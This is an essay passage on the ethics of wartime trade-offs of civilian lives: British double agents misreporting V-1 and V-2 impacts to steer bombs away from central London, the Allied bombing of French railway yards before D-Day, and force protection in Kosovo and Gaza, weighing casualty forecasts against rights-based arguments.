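The V-1's guidance system was inaccurate, so the Germans needed to know where their bombs were falling to correct their aim. They wanted to know the mean point of impact, the average position of all the hits. If the hits averaged four miles short of the target, the Germans could add four miles to the range. But British censors controlled the newspapers, and German aircraft could not fly over London to look, so the Germans asked their spies there to report the time and place of each explosion. Many of those spies were by then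 double agents, who sent only what their British controllers wanted the Germans to hear.

Burri (2015), in *A Rights-Based Perspective on Permissible Harm*, reconstructs how the government used this opportunity, partly from Cabinet papers. The British believed the Germans were aiming at Charing Cross, in central London. In the first days of the attack, the mean point of impact was in Dulwich, about four miles to the south-east. Sir Samuel Findlater Stewart, who chaired the committee organising Britain's home defence, wanted the Germans to think their bombs were flying too far. The agents would report real explosions, choosing the ones that suited this story. If eight bombs out of ten fell in the south-east and two in the north-west, for example, an agent could report the two and leave out most of the eight. The Germans would then shorten the range, and because the bombs came from the south-east,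 they would land even further from the centre, where fewer people lived.

The agents could not report whatever they liked. Masterman, who helped to run them, explains in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* (1972) that if a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, it was useless to say that it had hit a cinema in Islington, because the truth would soon reach Germany. The Germans also believed a source called Ostro, whom the British did not control and whose reports were almost entirely false. The British plotted Ostro's reports on a map and had their own agents send whatever would bring the average reported location back to where they wanted it.

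The V-2 required a different deception because the Germans could calculate when each rocket had landed. The agents reported the locations of real explosions in central London but gave the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short.

### Six weeks of argument

Findlater Stewart put his plan to the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, on 5 July. Two days later they told him to go ahead for the time being. But because civilian lives were at stake, they did not think they had the authority to decide, so they asked the War Cabinet to approve the plan.

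The War Cabinet discussed the plan on 28 July, with Churchill absent, and rejected it. Ministers thought "it would be a serious matter to assume any direct degree of responsibility" for where the bombs fell. They did not think the government should authorise heavier casualties in parts of south London, and thought their position would be indefensible if the public found out. They told the deception staff to confuse the enemy instead.

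Findlater Stewart replied on 31 July that this was impracticable. The agents had to report something to keep the Germans' trust, and the Germans would average whatever they received, so even haphazard reports would indicate a location. Accurate reports would help the Germans hit central London. As a compromise, he suggested leaving the mean point of impact in Dulwich and using the agents to stop the Germans from moving it, especially to the north.

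Burri thinks he dismissed the ministers' idea too quickly. The agents could have contradicted one another, given exact places but vague times, or announced that they were leaving London to save their lives. Garbo, one of the most trusted agents, did stall by pretending the police had arrested him at a bomb site for asking too many questions. But if every agent had become useless at the same time, the Germans would probably have stopped relying on them, and the British wanted to keep them for later deceptions.

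On 15 August, with Churchill present, the War Cabinet gave way. It told the deception staff to make sure that the Germans did not move their aim towards the north-west, and to keep confirming the German belief that the range did not need lengthening. The staff were also "at liberty, within limits" to strengthen that belief. Masterman calls these terms "somewhat grudging". They do not clearly authorise moving the bombs further out, but the historian Michael Howard thinks the staff felt free to try this to a slight extent.

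Over the whole campaign, the V-1s' mean point of impact was in Beckenham, eight miles south-east of Charing Cross, while German intelligence maps showed the bombs hitting central London. Burri takes this to support the view that the deception staff went ahead with the original plan. Masterman cites a scientist's calculation of how many more people would have died if the bombs had landed five miles further west, and claims part of the credit for saving "many thousands of lives". The scientist, who knew nothing of the deception, attributed the short range to German error. The bombs were already falling short before the agents sent any false reports, so his figure measures the effect of where the bombs landed but not how much the agents changed where they landed.

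### What the experts forecast

The government's estimates come from a 2 August report by Duncan Sandys, who chaired the Cabinet committee on defence against the V-weapons and was the member of parliament for Norwood, in south London.

| Mean point of impact | Deaths per month | Serious injuries per month |
|---|---|---|
| Six miles south-east of its position in Dulwich | 1,600 fewer | 4,600 fewer |
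| Dulwich | No change | No change |
| Charing Cross | 500 more | 1,600 more |

The gap between the best and worst outcomes is therefore 2,100 deaths a month. In a 2016 blog post, Burri gives it as 2,200, citing the same document. The ministers' order to confuse the enemy would have led to 2,100 more deaths a month than redirection only if the bombs had moved to the centre as a result. If they had stayed on Dulwich, the difference would have been 1,600.

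The estimates also date from five days after the ministers refused on 28 July, so the ministers may not have had them when they made that decision. By the time they changed their minds, they had the estimates or could have asked for them.

Alexander's figures allow a rough check. Over the whole campaign, V-1s killed about 2.6 people for every bomb that reached London, including some victims who lived elsewhere. In the first month or so, 1,270 bombs reached London, which at that rate comes to about 2,950 deaths a month. Between 15 July and 5 September, 1,070 did, which comes to about 1,600 deaths a month. To save the forecast 1,600 people a month, redirection would have had to prevent more than half of all V-1 deaths at the earlier rate and all of them at the later rate. The forecast probably assumed that the bombardment would go on as it had begun. But the Germans launched fewer bombs per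 day, and the defenders destroyed 59% of the bombs they saw in the second period, up from 42% in the first.

By mid-August, the ministers could reasonably have asked for a new estimate. But even half the original saving would have been 800 lives a month, and they did not base their refusal on doubts about the numbers.

### Whether ministers refused to "act as God"

Herbert Morrison, the minister responsible for civil defence, is supposed to have asked his colleagues what right they had to "act as God" by deciding that one man should die and another survive because of where they lived. The story comes from Sefton Delmer, who worked for British intelligence and published it in 1971. He based his account on the brief report of the meeting that reached the deception staff, and wrote only that Morrison "was said" to have asked this. The story is hearsay, so it isn't reliable evidence of why the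 ministers refused, but philosophers have used it as a starting point for asking what good reason the ministers could have had.

Jonathan Glover (1977) took Morrison to mean that it is worse to do harm than to allow it. On this reading, the government would be killing people in south London if it redirected the bombs, but merely letting the Germans kill people in the centre if it did not. Glover rejected the distinction.

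Burri points out that Glover describes a choice nobody faced. In Glover's version, the bombs are already hitting central London, and the government must either confirm this to the Germans or lie to them and send the bombs to a part of London that has so far escaped. Even on these facts, both options involve acting, because the agents would have to send reports in either case. Burri compares the choice to one about a runaway trolley that will kill five people if you press one button and one person if you press another.

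The distinction does not fit the real choice any better. The ministers ordered the agents to send confusing messages, not to stop reporting, and those messages would probably have led to the deaths of some people who would otherwise have lived. Nobody could have predicted who those people would be, but that does not make the ministers' role less active, just as someone who stabs a person hidden behind a curtain is no less active than someone who can see the victim.

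John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1992) used the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended from foreseen harm. They thought people could reasonably disagree about whether the deaths in south London would be a means of saving the centre or a side effect, and that this might explain why the ministers and their advisers disagreed. This is hard to believe, because everyone who supported the plan would have been delighted if all the redirected bombs had landed in empty fields.

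Burri finds a better argument for their view in the details of the deception. To make the Germans think they were overshooting, the agents needed real explosions in north-west London to report, and these would usually kill people. The plan therefore depended on events that involved deaths. She answers that each of these bombs would already have fallen before anyone made use of it, and that nobody would have caused it to fall for that purpose.

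She adds Frances Kamm's distinction between acting in order to produce an effect and acting only because you expect that effect. Suppose you give a party only because you expect your guests to enjoy it so much that they feel obliged to help clean up. Making them feel obliged is not your aim, and you need not do anything else to make them feel that way. Similarly, Findlater Stewart counted on some bombs continuing to hit the north-west, but his plan did not commit him to making them do so.

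This argument also cannot explain the ministers' refusal because they were worried about the people in the south. The deaths that the agents would have exploited were in north-west and central London, among the people the plan was meant to protect.

### Sharing a burden and bearing the brunt

Burri thinks the ministers had a better reason, namely that a government owes all its citizens equal protection. The people of Dulwich and Beckenham could appeal to this duty, unlike the French civilians whom Allied bombers killed that year in attacks on railways. One answer is that the government gives everyone equal concern by counting each life once and minimising total deaths. One could add that Londoners, like Taurek's islanders, could have agreed to this policy in advance.

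Burri replies with an example in which an evil state credibly threatens to bomb several of its neighbour's cities unless the neighbour hands over a hundred citizens for execution. Handing them over might minimise deaths, but nobody would say that it treats all citizens equally. Minimising deaths can therefore conflict with equal concern, but the example does not show that it did in London, where the government would not have handed anybody over to certain death.

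Raising some people's risk to lower the risk of others does not always show unequal concern either. The government placed fighters, anti-aircraft guns and balloons in the bombs' path, mostly over thinly populated parts of south-east England. These defences brought bombs down on people the bombs would otherwise have flown over. Burri thinks the defences were fair, because people in the countryside ran a small risk to help Londoners, who were still in much greater danger. She could not find casualty figures and assumes that few civilians, if any, died as a result.

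The history of the air defences mostly supports her. According to his despatch in The Gazette, Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded them, ordered his fighters in June to patrol the Channel and the land between the coast and the gun belt, which was then on the Kent Downs. Some of the bombs they shot down must have landed in that area. On 13 July Hill ordered almost 1,000 guns to the Kent and Sussex coast, mainly to keep the guns and fighters out of each other's way and make better use of new radar and fuses. The note explaining the move also listed the advantage that shells would fall into the sea, where they would not injure civilians or damage property. The move reduced the danger from the guns to the countryside, although the fighters now had more room to shoot down bombs over land.

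According to Burri, redirection was different because it meant choosing which area would have to bear the brunt, not making a safer area share the burden. An invented example shows what this distinction depends on. Suppose that 400,000 people live around the present mean point of impact, 150,000 live around a new one further out, and 100,000 live in the countryside on the bombs' route. The table gives each person's monthly risk of death per 10,000.

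| | Present point of impact | New point further out | Countryside | Expected deaths per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 1 | 0 | 175 |
| Guns and fighters over the countryside | 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 133 |
| Redirect the bombs | 1 | 4 | 0 | 100 |

A bomb kills people who are close to it, so a person's risk depends on how many bombs fall nearby, not on how many neighbours they have. If the scatter of the bombs stays the same, people at the new point run about the same risk as people at the old one did, but there are fewer of them.

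The guns add 0.2 to the risk of people in the countryside, who started with none, and take 1 away from Londoners, who started with 4. The Londoners are still much worse off. Redirection swaps the risks of the two London districts. Each person in the outer district has a complaint of 3 in 10,000 against it, and each person in the inner district has an equal complaint against doing nothing. Under Plan Concentrated, by contrast, a soldier in the exposed company had a complaint more than six times as large as anyone else's. Someone who compares individual complaints and uses numbers to break ties should therefore choose redirection.

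Burri's objection must then depend on the government choosing who will be worst off. But she accepts that using the agents to keep the bombs on Dulwich is also such a choice. The ministers were willing to leave the bombs there only because it was not central London. The confusion plan was the only one that did not single anyone out, because it left the government ignorant of whom it had endangered. This is not much better than losing the names of the children in Rüger's vaccine case. A fair draw at least gives people known and equal chances, while confusing messages might have sent the bombs anywhere, including to the most crowded part of the city.

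A government can also show unequal concern without raising anyone's risk. In another of Burri's examples, kidnappers are about to execute a hundred citizens. Special forces can either attempt a rescue that is almost certain to save twenty of them or one that has a 20% chance of saving all hundred and an 80% chance of saving nobody. The expected number of deaths is about eighty in both cases, but Burri thinks the first rescue fails to show equal concern for the other eighty. The ministers had no option like the second rescue. In her blog post, she concludes that they were right to care about equality but gave it too much weight, because their own plan would not have protected people equally.

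### Leaving the bombs on Dulwich

If leaving the bombs on Dulwich singled people out just as much as moving them, Findlater Stewart's compromise needs some other justification. Burri finds one in the right to life. This right requires a state not to kill its citizens or expose them to danger, and also to protect them from others. On the view she considers, the duty not to harm is much stronger than the duty to protect. Delmer had remarked that in total war it might be necessary to risk a battalion to protect a brigade, but the government may not risk some citizens to protect others as it may with troops.

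Burri distinguishes between infringing a right, which can be justified, and violating it, which can't. Even using the guns infringed the rights of people in the countryside, since it exposed them to some danger. But the sacrifice was small, the benefit was large, and the people who benefited had been less fortunate. A person who takes his own rights seriously can accept such a demand, but it is harder to accept having to bear the worst of an attack so that others can escape it.

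The argument for keeping the bombs on Dulwich is that they would presumably have gone on falling around there if the government had cut off all contact with the Germans. Keeping them there would therefore have made nobody worse off than if the government had done nothing. Kamm thinks this feature makes some killings less bad, because it makes them more like letting someone die. If Wimbledon were as crowded as Dulwich, moving the bombs there would endanger one person for every person it protected. Burri thinks that in that case the government should leave the bombs where they were, build more shelters in Dulwich and attack the launch sites.

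Masterman's account of Ostro creates a problem for this argument. If the British had kept silent, the Germans would still have had Ostro's reports, which they believed even though they were almost entirely false. Nobody knows where those reports would have led the Germans to move their aim. The government therefore couldn't be sure that keeping the bombs on Dulwich would leave its residents no worse off than silence would.

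Even if the government could have been sure, Wimbledon is an easy case because the number of deaths stays the same. In the real case, leaving the bombs on Dulwich meant an estimated 1,600 more deaths each month than moving them further out. A resident of Dulwich who knows the government could have made him much safer cares a good deal less that he is no worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Burri's condition

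In a later article, *Why moral theorizing needs real cases*, Burri (2020) again concludes that the ministers had a moral reason for their doubts, but that redirecting the bombs could still have been part of the best response to the attacks. She adds a condition, set out in detail in the earlier thesis, that the government must then try just as hard to stop the attacks as it should have tried if it had not redirected them.

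She reaches this condition by asking why the ministers thought the plan would be indefensible. They could easily have kept it secret during the war, so they need not have been thinking only of the next election. The poorer working classes lived in south London, while most politicians lived north of the river and worked in Whitehall, which the plan would keep safe. People in the worst-hit areas did not know that the government was using its agents to keep the bombs away from Whitehall and Buckingham Palace, but they were soon writing to newspapers that it would have made a far greater effort if the bombs had been falling there.

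Ministers could have tested their motives by imagining that the plan protected the poor at the expense of the rich. Burri thinks they would still have approved it, since it would save just as many lives. But if the bombs had been heading for their own homes, they would have insisted that the government deal with the threat quickly. People further out could fairly make the same demand.

The condition also applies to individuals. If you divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, and could still stop it by making a modest sacrifice, you must do as much to stop it as you would have had to do for the five. Otherwise you have endangered the one person partly to save yourself trouble.

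This is an attractive principle, but it conflicts with minimising deaths. In the invented example, a new defence that destroyed half of the bombs would save about 88 lives a month if the government had not redirected them and 50 if it had. A planner who only counted lives would therefore give the defence a lower priority after redirection, which Burri's condition forbids. On 18 June, at the War Cabinet's request, General Eisenhower gave attacks on V-1 sites priority over everything except a battlefield emergency, although he also needed the aircraft for the fighting in Normandy. Keeping that priority after the bombs were redirected might have meant more deaths among his soldiers. Burri does not say how far the government should go to keep its promise when it could save more lives elsewhere.

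It is also unclear whether the government met the condition. In February 1945 Churchill complained that he was not convinced the Air Ministry was trying as hard as it would have had to if the bombs were falling around Whitehall. The air secretary, Archibald Sinclair, replied that it was doing everything anyone could reasonably expect. Burri thinks we can't know whether the people of south London were right to feel neglected, because there may have been no way to stop the attacks without winning the war.

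### Overruling a forecast nobody disputed

The ministers were entitled to reject the plan even if they found no mistake in the forecast. The deception staff knew how to mislead the Germans, and Sandys could estimate the number of deaths, but neither could use that expertise to decide what a government owes the people it is about to endanger. The Chiefs of Staff recognised this when they referred the plan to the War Cabinet.

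Their mistake was to choose confusion instead. They had a reason not to decide which district would suffer most, but that was hardly a reason to prefer confusion, which would probably have led to more deaths without sharing the danger more equally. They would have done better to ask how much harm would result if the bombs kept falling on Dulwich, or what they could promise the people further out if they moved the bombs that way. They could have asked both questions while accepting the experts' forecast, and answering the second could have led to a better version of the experts' plan.

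On 26 January 1945 General Ismay, Churchill's chief military assistant, wrote that the Chiefs of Staff had had a bad experience when they brought ministers into the matter and that he did not want to risk it again. According to Masterman, the average position of the V-2 hits was then moving about two miles further east each week and was well outside London by the middle of February.

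## Bombing the French railways before D-Day

In May 1944, the War Cabinet gave way and let Allied bombers keep attacking railway yards in French and Belgian towns, so that German reinforcements could not reach Normandy quickly after the D-Day landings. The attacks killed more than ten thousand civilians. These people were neither enemies nor citizens of the countries bombing them, and the landings were supposed to free them. Less than three months later, the War Cabinet refused for the first time to steer flying bombs towards south London.

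### Why the bombers attacked railway yards

The Transportation Plan came from Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist known for studying monkeys and apes. The British government recruited him to study the effects of blast, and he became scientific adviser to Air Marshal Arthur Tedder in the Mediterranean (Foucrier, 2020, *Bombing France*). Zuckerman recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1990 that he had examined ground the Allies had captured to find out what their bombs had done. He concluded that raids on six railway centres between Naples and Palermo had almost paralysed the rail network before the Allies landed in Sicily.

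A large railway centre has locomotives, wagons and repair shops packed together, so a heavy raid destroys many at once and the fires spread the damage. Without locomotives and repair shops, trains far away also stop running. The Germans would then have to travel by road, which would take longer, wear out their vehicles, use scarce fuel and expose them to air attack. Air Chief Marshal Trafford Leigh-Mallory, who commanded the air forces assigned to the invasion, wrote in his despatch in The Gazette that he meant to force the enemy off the railways, at first within 150 miles of the battle.

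Many of these yards were in built-up areas, and bombs that missed them hit houses. At Noisy-le-Sec, near Paris, an April raid wrecked the station, destroyed 750 houses and killed 464 people.

General Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded the invasion, and Tedder, by then his deputy, supported the plan. Eisenhower remembered the landing at Salerno, Italy, in September 1943, when German armour counter-attacked at once and nearly drove the Americans into the sea. He expected the first five or six weeks in Normandy to be the most dangerous. The plan was meant to save soldiers' lives by making defeat on the beaches less likely. A successful landing would also bring the end of the war closer.

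*SHAEF's Air Problems, January-June 1944*, a chapter of the US Army's official history of Eisenhower's headquarters hosted by ibiblio, says the early version of the plan listed 39 targets in Germany and 33 in France and Belgium. Critics said this plan would do nothing for the invasion in the first twenty days, when the troops would need help most. The planners responded by dropping the German targets and adding French ones. That made military sense, but it moved the danger from enemy civilians to friendly ones.

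General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers, wanted to attack Germany's synthetic oil plants instead. He argued that a fuel shortage would weaken the Germans on every front, and that their fighters would have to take off to defend the plants. Tedder answered that the Germans already had enough fuel stored, so the raids would come too late to help the landings. On 25 March the commanders chose the railways. Eisenhower told them that, if there was no alternative, they needed to show only "some reduction of German transportation, however small". He was comparing uses for the bombers, but that standard would have allowed almost any number of French deaths.

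Tedder's forecasts were disputed, unlike those assumed in the question of overriding an AI planner. Railway experts who met in February disagreed about how much disruption the raids would cause and how much spare capacity the Germans had, according to the University of East Anglia's *Summarised proceedings of a meeting held at Allied Expeditionary Air Force Headquarters*, from Zuckerman's papers. In early April, British intelligence reported that the raids so far had not seriously hindered vital traffic.

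### How many people would die

The British Ministry of Home Security forecast 80,000 to 160,000 casualties, including the injured. It expected about a quarter of them to die, which would mean 20,000 to 40,000 deaths. Air University, part of the US Air Force, gives an estimate of 100,000 casualties.

Zuckerman checked the calculations and reduced the forecast to between 8,000 and 16,000 "victims", Foucrier's term, which may or may not include the injured. Dodd and Knapp (2008), in *How many Frenchmen did you kill?*, explain that the original estimate had exaggerated the weight of bombs the plan would need.

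| | Deaths | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Home Security forecast | 20,000–40,000 | Not given separately |
| Churchill's limit | 10,000 | No limit |
| German and Vichy figures at the end of May, as Tedder reported them | 10,776 | Not given |
| Dodd and Knapp, from accounts of separate raids | Just under 11,000 | Not given |
| Foucrier | 12,000–15,000 | 20,000 |

Dodd and Knapp's total leaves out targets south of Lyon and Saint-Étienne, which probably explains much of the gap between the last two rows. An American raid on Marseille on 27 May killed 1,752 people, and adding those deaths raises the total to about 12,700. Foucrier's range is therefore the best present estimate. The bombing killed fewer people than the ministry had feared but more than Churchill had allowed.

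### Churchill's limit and Roosevelt's answer

Churchill doubted that the plan would achieve enough to justify "slaughtering" French civilians. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, thought the French might accept deaths "in the heat of battle" but not deaths from a calculated plan. He worried that they would contrast the Russians, who were defeating German armies, with the British and Americans, who were killing French women and children. The ministers objected mostly because of how France would feel towards Britain after the war, and said less about what the Allies owed the people living near the rail yards.

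The bombers had already hit 32 of the 79 targets then on the list by 26 April, while the ministers were still arguing about the plan. Field Marshal Alan Brooke, the head of the British army, had doubted the plan from the start, but a week earlier he had decided to support it rather than change course so close to D-Day. Overriding the plan might have been practical in February, when there was time to prepare an alternative, but by late April it was becoming dangerous in itself.

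The War Cabinet asked for a plan that would kill no more than 100 people per target, and Churchill proposed a limit of 10,000 deaths for the whole programme. Eisenhower replied on 2 May that the success of D-Day depended on the raids. Five days later Churchill appealed to President Roosevelt. In the message, which Jewish Journal quotes, he warned that the bombing might "leave a legacy of hate" and asked Roosevelt to consider the matter "from the highest political standpoint".

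Roosevelt answered on 11 May that he was "not prepared to impose from this distance any restriction on military action" that the commanders thought might endanger the invasion or lead to more Allied soldiers' deaths. He called the French deaths regrettable but did not say whether any number would be too many. Churchill had asked a political question. It was sensible to trust Eisenhower's judgement about how to get an army ashore, but he had no special knowledge of how many French lives a better chance of success was worth.

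Invented figures can illustrate how much the plan had to achieve. Suppose a failed landing would have led to 200,000 more deaths than a successful one, counting soldiers, prisoners and people under occupation. A plan that killed 13,500 civilians would then reduce total deaths only if it lowered the chance of failure by more than about 7 percentage points. If the ministry's forecast of civilian deaths had been right, the reduction would have had to be 10 to 20 points.

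### Whether there was a less deadly way

Rail traffic fell from an index of 100 in January and February to 69 by 19 May, 38 by 9 June and 23 by mid-July. Zuckerman thought French and German railway records proved him right. Dodd and Knapp report that by late May trains across northern France were carrying almost nothing but German military supplies.

It is less clear that the raids on the yards were responsible. The American bomber commanders credited attacks on bridges. By D-Day the Allies had dropped about 71,000 tons of bombs on rail centres and only 4,400 tons on bridges, yet the bridge attacks helped close every rail route over the Seine north of Paris from 26 May. Tedder had rejected a plan to attack only railway and road bridges because he had been told it would take far too many bombs. Trials before D-Day showed that bridges took many fewer bombs than expected.

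Foucrier adds that the railways were already in very poor condition after four years of occupation and that many German units had to move on foot, by bicycle or by horse. Hitler also kept some of his best troops near Calais until the end of July because he expected the main landing there. Foucrier thinks the plan made a bad situation worse for the Germans but may not have been absolutely necessary.

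If attacking bridges would have been enough, the families beside the yards have a very strong complaint, because the Allies could have achieved the same result with a small fraction of the bombs. In March, Tedder could reasonably believe that it would not be enough. Once the trials had shown otherwise, he had good reason to reconsider bombing the remaining yards, especially those in crowded districts. But attacks on bridges could only partly replace attacks on yards, because the Allies put off the main attacks on the Seine bridges until about the last week before D-Day for security.

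Free French officials thought sabotage would get better results with fewer casualties. But London couldn't organise sabotage systematically, whereas Eisenhower's headquarters could order a raid and assess the damage within hours. Eisenhower also rejected a suggestion to bomb troop concentrations and supply dumps, which he thought would probably kill four French people for every German.

### Killing friends without asking them

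The Allies themselves killed people by bombing the French railways, whereas the Germans would still be the ones firing the flying bombs if the British deceived them about where the bombs were landing. Anyone who thinks, like Burri, that the duty not to harm people may be much stronger than the duty to protect them should therefore find the railway plan harder to justify than the deception. A British minister's special duty to protect British citizens would not excuse the plan either, since a duty to protect one's own people does not by itself permit killing others.

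The plan is easier to defend under the doctrine of double effect, because the deaths did not help stop the trains and the crews were aiming at the yards, not the houses around them. The railway raids had no orders like those of January 1943, when the Air Ministry let Bomber Command choose any aiming point in the French ports used by German submarines, even if that meant devastating the inhabited areas. However, double effect requires the good achieved to be large enough to justify the deaths, and it includes no rule for who may decide that on behalf of the people who will die.

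On 5 April René Massigli, who handled foreign affairs for the French Committee of National Liberation, the Free French leadership in Algiers, asked for the French to be involved in choosing targets. The British Foreign Office liked the idea, partly because the committee would then share the responsibility. The Chiefs of Staff thought it was too late and did not want to associate a Frenchman with plans that would kill so many French people. Churchill rejected the request because it would give General de Gaulle "another opportunity of obtruding himself".

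Eisenhower's staff talked to General Koenig, who commanded the French forces in Britain. He was more willing than they were to accept French deaths, telling them, "We would take twice the anticipated loss to be rid of the Germans." If he had a loss of 10,000 in mind, the actual death toll was within the 20,000 he would have accepted. But no voter had chosen Koenig or his committee, and he didn't share the risk faced by people living near the railway yards.

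His remark is still some evidence of what French people thought, and there is other evidence. In May a director of the French railways and resistance movements submitted a plan that recommended bombing marshalling yards, according to the University of East Anglia's *Strategic Bombing Plan, 6/5/44*. The Free French committee reported that people supported accurate attacks on legitimate targets but objected to high-altitude bombing that seemed indiscriminate and to bombs with delayed fuses. This suggests that many French people would have accepted the bombing on certain conditions. The Allies made it harder to learn and meet those conditions by keeping the French out of the choice of targets.

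### What liberation was worth to the people beside the yards

Eisenhower told Churchill that nobody had a greater interest in the invasion's success than the French, who were "now slaves". That was true of France as a whole, but a family who lost a child at Noisy-le-Sec gained no more from liberation than a family in a village that was not bombed. The benefit to the country cannot compensate the bereaved family for a loss that most families did not suffer.

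A better argument is that French civilians could reasonably have accepted the policy before anybody knew where the bombs would fall. France had about 40 million people, so 13,500 deaths amount to a risk of about one in 3,000 for each person. In return, everyone would have had a better chance of early liberation. A failed invasion would have meant more deportations, reprisals and bombing, and Dodd and Knapp estimate that Allied bombing killed perhaps 60,000 French civilians in the whole war.

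But the people beside the yards, like the southerners on Taurek's island, knew where they lived. If a million people lived close enough to be in danger, their average risk was 1.35%, about forty times the national figure. The Allies did not ask railwaymen whether they accepted the danger, though some might have, as members of the Resistance accepted greater dangers.

Comparing individual complaints may not favour the railwayman. Suppose cancelling the raids would have made a failed landing 10 percentage points more likely, and a failure would have led to another 100,000 French deaths. Someone living far from any rail yard would then have faced an extra risk of death of only 0.025 points, compared with the railwayman's 1.35. But a soldier in the first landings might have had a larger complaint than either. If the raids reduced his risk of death by 3 points, an ex ante contractualist who gives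 soldiers and civilians equal weight should support the raids.

Even if the plan was justified, the Allies owed something to the families it harmed. In September 1944 Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, started a collection for French children who had suffered from Allied bombing or whose parents the Germans had shot for helping airmen. It raised £12,765, rather less than the price of one Lancaster bomber, with each donor limited to a shilling.

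### What changed short of cancellation

The ministers' objections changed the plan. Leigh-Mallory reported on 19 April that the government had cleared only 14 of the 27 targets he had asked to bomb, and only five of those for unrestricted bombing. Tedder later agreed to bomb only places where he expected no more than 100 deaths. Eisenhower set up a committee of experts to help Tedder supervise the raids, and on 2 June he formally instructed the bomber commanders to keep civilian casualties as low as possible.

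Targets not approved in April, presumably the most dangerous ones, had to wait. Postponing a raid saves lives only if people leave in the meantime, the bombing becomes more accurate or the raid turns out to be unnecessary. It can also push more raids into the final weeks. The German and Vichy death count, which Tedder thought was too high, rose from 6,062 on 23 May to 10,776 a week later.

Warnings could have helped people leave, but if the Allies had named a yard, German gunners would also have known where to expect the bombers. The War Cabinet had faced this problem over the submarine ports in 1943, when it agreed to tell people in general terms to leave the coast but refused to be more specific, to protect the aircrews. A general warning is much less useful to a railway worker, who cannot easily leave his job for weeks on the chance that his yard is a target.

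### Whether the cap made the plan fairer

Churchill's limit of 10,000 deaths restricted only the total, so it would have allowed all 10,000 to die in one city. On 23 May Tedder told him that there was a "credit balance" of 3,938 deaths. By this accounting, if a raid killed fewer people than expected in Rouen, the bombers could kill more in Lyon. A fair limit would give the people of Lyon some protection that did not depend on how many had died elsewhere.

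The limit of 100 deaths per target seems fairer because no town would have to suffer too much for the rest. It also fitted the overall limit, since 100 deaths at each of 79 targets would make 7,900. But it applied to the number of deaths in a place and not to each person's risk. Imagine that the bombers could disrupt the same traffic by attacking either one yard in a city or two yards in small towns:

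| | People in danger | Expected deaths | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One city yard | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% |
| Two small-town yards | 3,000 at each | 90 at each, 180 in all | 3% |

The limit rules out the city yard, although attacking it would kill fewer people and put each resident at much lower risk. A rule meant to protect individuals would have limited each resident's risk, and planners would still have had to compare total deaths.

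Neither limit was strictly enforced. The raid on Marseille killed more than seventeen times as many people as the limit for a single target allowed. The raids continued after the German and Vichy death counts passed 10,000 at the end of May. Churchill complained to Tedder, "I am afraid you are piling up an awful load of hate", but he did not stop him. The limits probably made planners more careful, since they had to justify individual targets and Churchill kept asking for the latest count. But his main fear was that France would turn against its allies, and a limit on total deaths addressed that fear better than a guarantee to each town.

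The limit also applied only to the railway plan. In July, Allied bombers supporting the ground attack killed about 2,000 people in Caen. Tedder had warned Churchill that deaths there and elsewhere would "dwarf" the 10,000 from the railway raids, but Churchill didn't pursue the matter. He had told Roosevelt that once British and American soldiers were dying in larger numbers, people would see civilian deaths in a different proportion. That may explain why he stopped asking, but people in Caen had as much to lose as those living near the railway targets.

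## Kosovo and Gaza: soldiers' lives against foreign civilians' lives

Some of the pilots who bombed occupied France were French. Lefkowitz (2009), in *Partiality and Weighing Harm to Non-Combatants*, quotes one of them, Pierre Mendès-France, who recalled that the problem of bombing his own country led his unit to specialise in very low attacks. These were more accurate but more dangerous for the crews. By contrast, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 to stop Serbian forces from persecuting ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, its pilots mostly flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft fire to reach them, and none died in combat.

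Flying high is a form of force protection, which means lowering the risk to one's own soldiers, sometimes by raising it for others. McMahan (2010), in *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, traces NATO's caution to Somalia, where the deaths of eighteen American soldiers had hurt the Clinton administration. He thinks NATO killed more civilians, including some of the Albanians it meant to protect, because it flew high and kept ground troops out.

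### Whether flying lower would have saved civilians

A committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal put civilian deaths at about 500. Human Rights Watch reached a similar figure, while the Yugoslav government claimed many more. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) gives a rough figure of more than a thousand and perhaps several thousand, which is hard to reconcile with either investigation.

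Nobody knows how many of the 500 would have lived if the pilots had flown lower. On 14 April 1999 NATO aircraft attacked a column of vehicles near Djakovica, killing about 70 Albanian refugees whom the crews had mistaken for Serbian forces. From a lower height, the crews might have recognised the refugees' tractors. But flying lower would not have saved the sixteen people killed in Belgrade's television headquarters, which NATO hit on purpose, or the three killed in the Chinese embassy, which planners had mistaken for another building. The committee accepted that a crew at 15,000 feet might be unable to check a target with the naked eye, but thought that modern equipment had made up for this in the vast majority of cases.

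An invasion might have made a bigger difference. Sloane reports in *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality* that many analysts think ground troops would have posed less danger to Serbian and Albanian civilians. NATO governments ruled them out because they believed their voters would not tolerate casualties.

### The count in Gaza

According to *Operation Cast Lead and the Ethics of Just War* (Kasher, 2009), Israel began a large operation in Gaza on 27 December 2008, after eight years of rocket attacks, and declared a ceasefire 22 days later. The Israeli military, the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights each counted the Palestinian dead.

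| | Palestinians killed | Civilians | Not counted as civilians or fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli military | 1,166 | 295 | 162 men it could not classify |
| B'Tselem | 1,387 | 773 | 248 police officers and 36 others |
| Palestinian Centre for Human Rights | 1,417 | 926 | 255 police officers |

Ten Israeli soldiers died, four from friendly fire. McMahan estimates that Israeli forces killed more than a hundred Palestinian civilians for every Israeli soldier whom Palestinian fighters killed. B'Tselem's count gives a ratio of about 129 to one, but the Israeli military's gives 49 to one.

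Even if everyone agreed on a ratio, we would not know how many civilians died because Israel was protecting its soldiers, since some would have died however carefully the soldiers had fought. To judge the choice of tactics, we would need to estimate how many people on each side would have died if Israel had fought differently.

### Ten soldiers or fifteen civilians

Luban describes the choice through a general case in which an army attacks a city where enemy fighters live among civilians. In Close Engagement, soldiers go from house to house and hold their fire when civilians are present, except in clear self-defence. In Distant Engagement, they destroy buildings with artillery or aircraft.

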